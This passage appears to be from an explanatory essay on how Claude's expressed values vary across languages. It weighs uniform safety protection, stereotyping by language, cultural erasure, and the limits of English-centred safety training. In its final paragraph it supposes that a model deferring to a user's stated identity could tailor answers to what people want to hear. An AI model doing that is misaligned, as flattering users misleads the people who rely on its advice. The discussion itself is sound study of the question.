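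Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the variation it found in Claude's expressed values is desirable. Some of it may mean that Claude matches the intended behaviour less closely in certain languages and serves their speakers less well. The constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, doesn't specify how those values should vary by language.

The case for uniform values is strongest where people need protection. A Yoruba speaker has as much right as an English speaker to a chatbot that won't help someone defraud them. Language is also a poor guide to what a person believes. Someone who writes in Arabic may live in Chicago, or may be gay and asking for advice about it. A model that adopts the supposed values of Arabic speakers would stereotype that person.

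Even an accurate national average can be a poor guide to advice. India's survey answers imply a score of 2.08 on women's careers after marriage, well towards the group-minded end. By the audit's measure, a model that advised a woman to keep her job would be biased, and it would have to side with her in-laws more often to be unbiased. But the people who ask a chatbot about such a conflict may well be those who disagree with the majority.

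However, a single standard seems at present to come mostly from rich, Western countries. In many families, looking after one's parents is part of a good life, and advice that treats it as a sacrifice of independence rests on a wrong assumption. One such answer does little harm, but the same few models advise people all over the world. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) call one form of this risk cultural erasure and weigh it against the benefits of making a model represent all languages alike. Bu and colleagues' consistency loss, which trains a model to treat translations of a request alike, could carry the same risk if developers used it on questions about family or religion.

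Vicario and colleagues suggest that differences between a model's answers in different languages are errors when a question has a correct answer that people can check, but that identical answers may be the distortion when the answer depends on social and cultural norms. This distinction helps with arithmetic and table manners, but the hardest cases are those where people disagree about which kind of question it is, such as whether a daughter has the right to refuse a marriage.

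Refusal is less divisive than it seems, because protecting people equally requires local knowledge. Oppong and colleagues conclude that English-centred safety training poorly captures culturally specific expressions of harm, and the low refusal rates on IndoSafety suggest the same. A model that refuses everywhere to help stir up violence between neighbours still needs to know which rumours would do so in Java.

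Where variation in a model's values is desirable, it probably shouldn't be based on language. Both the survey comparison and the advice audit found that models respond more to a stated country than to the language of the prompt, and a user's own account of their situation is more informative than either. But a model that defers to whatever identity a user states could end up tailoring its answers to what people with that identity supposedly want to hear. Anthropic says that deciding how Claude's values should vary would mean weighing the views of the people who speak each language, and that it doesn't yet know what kinds of variation they want.
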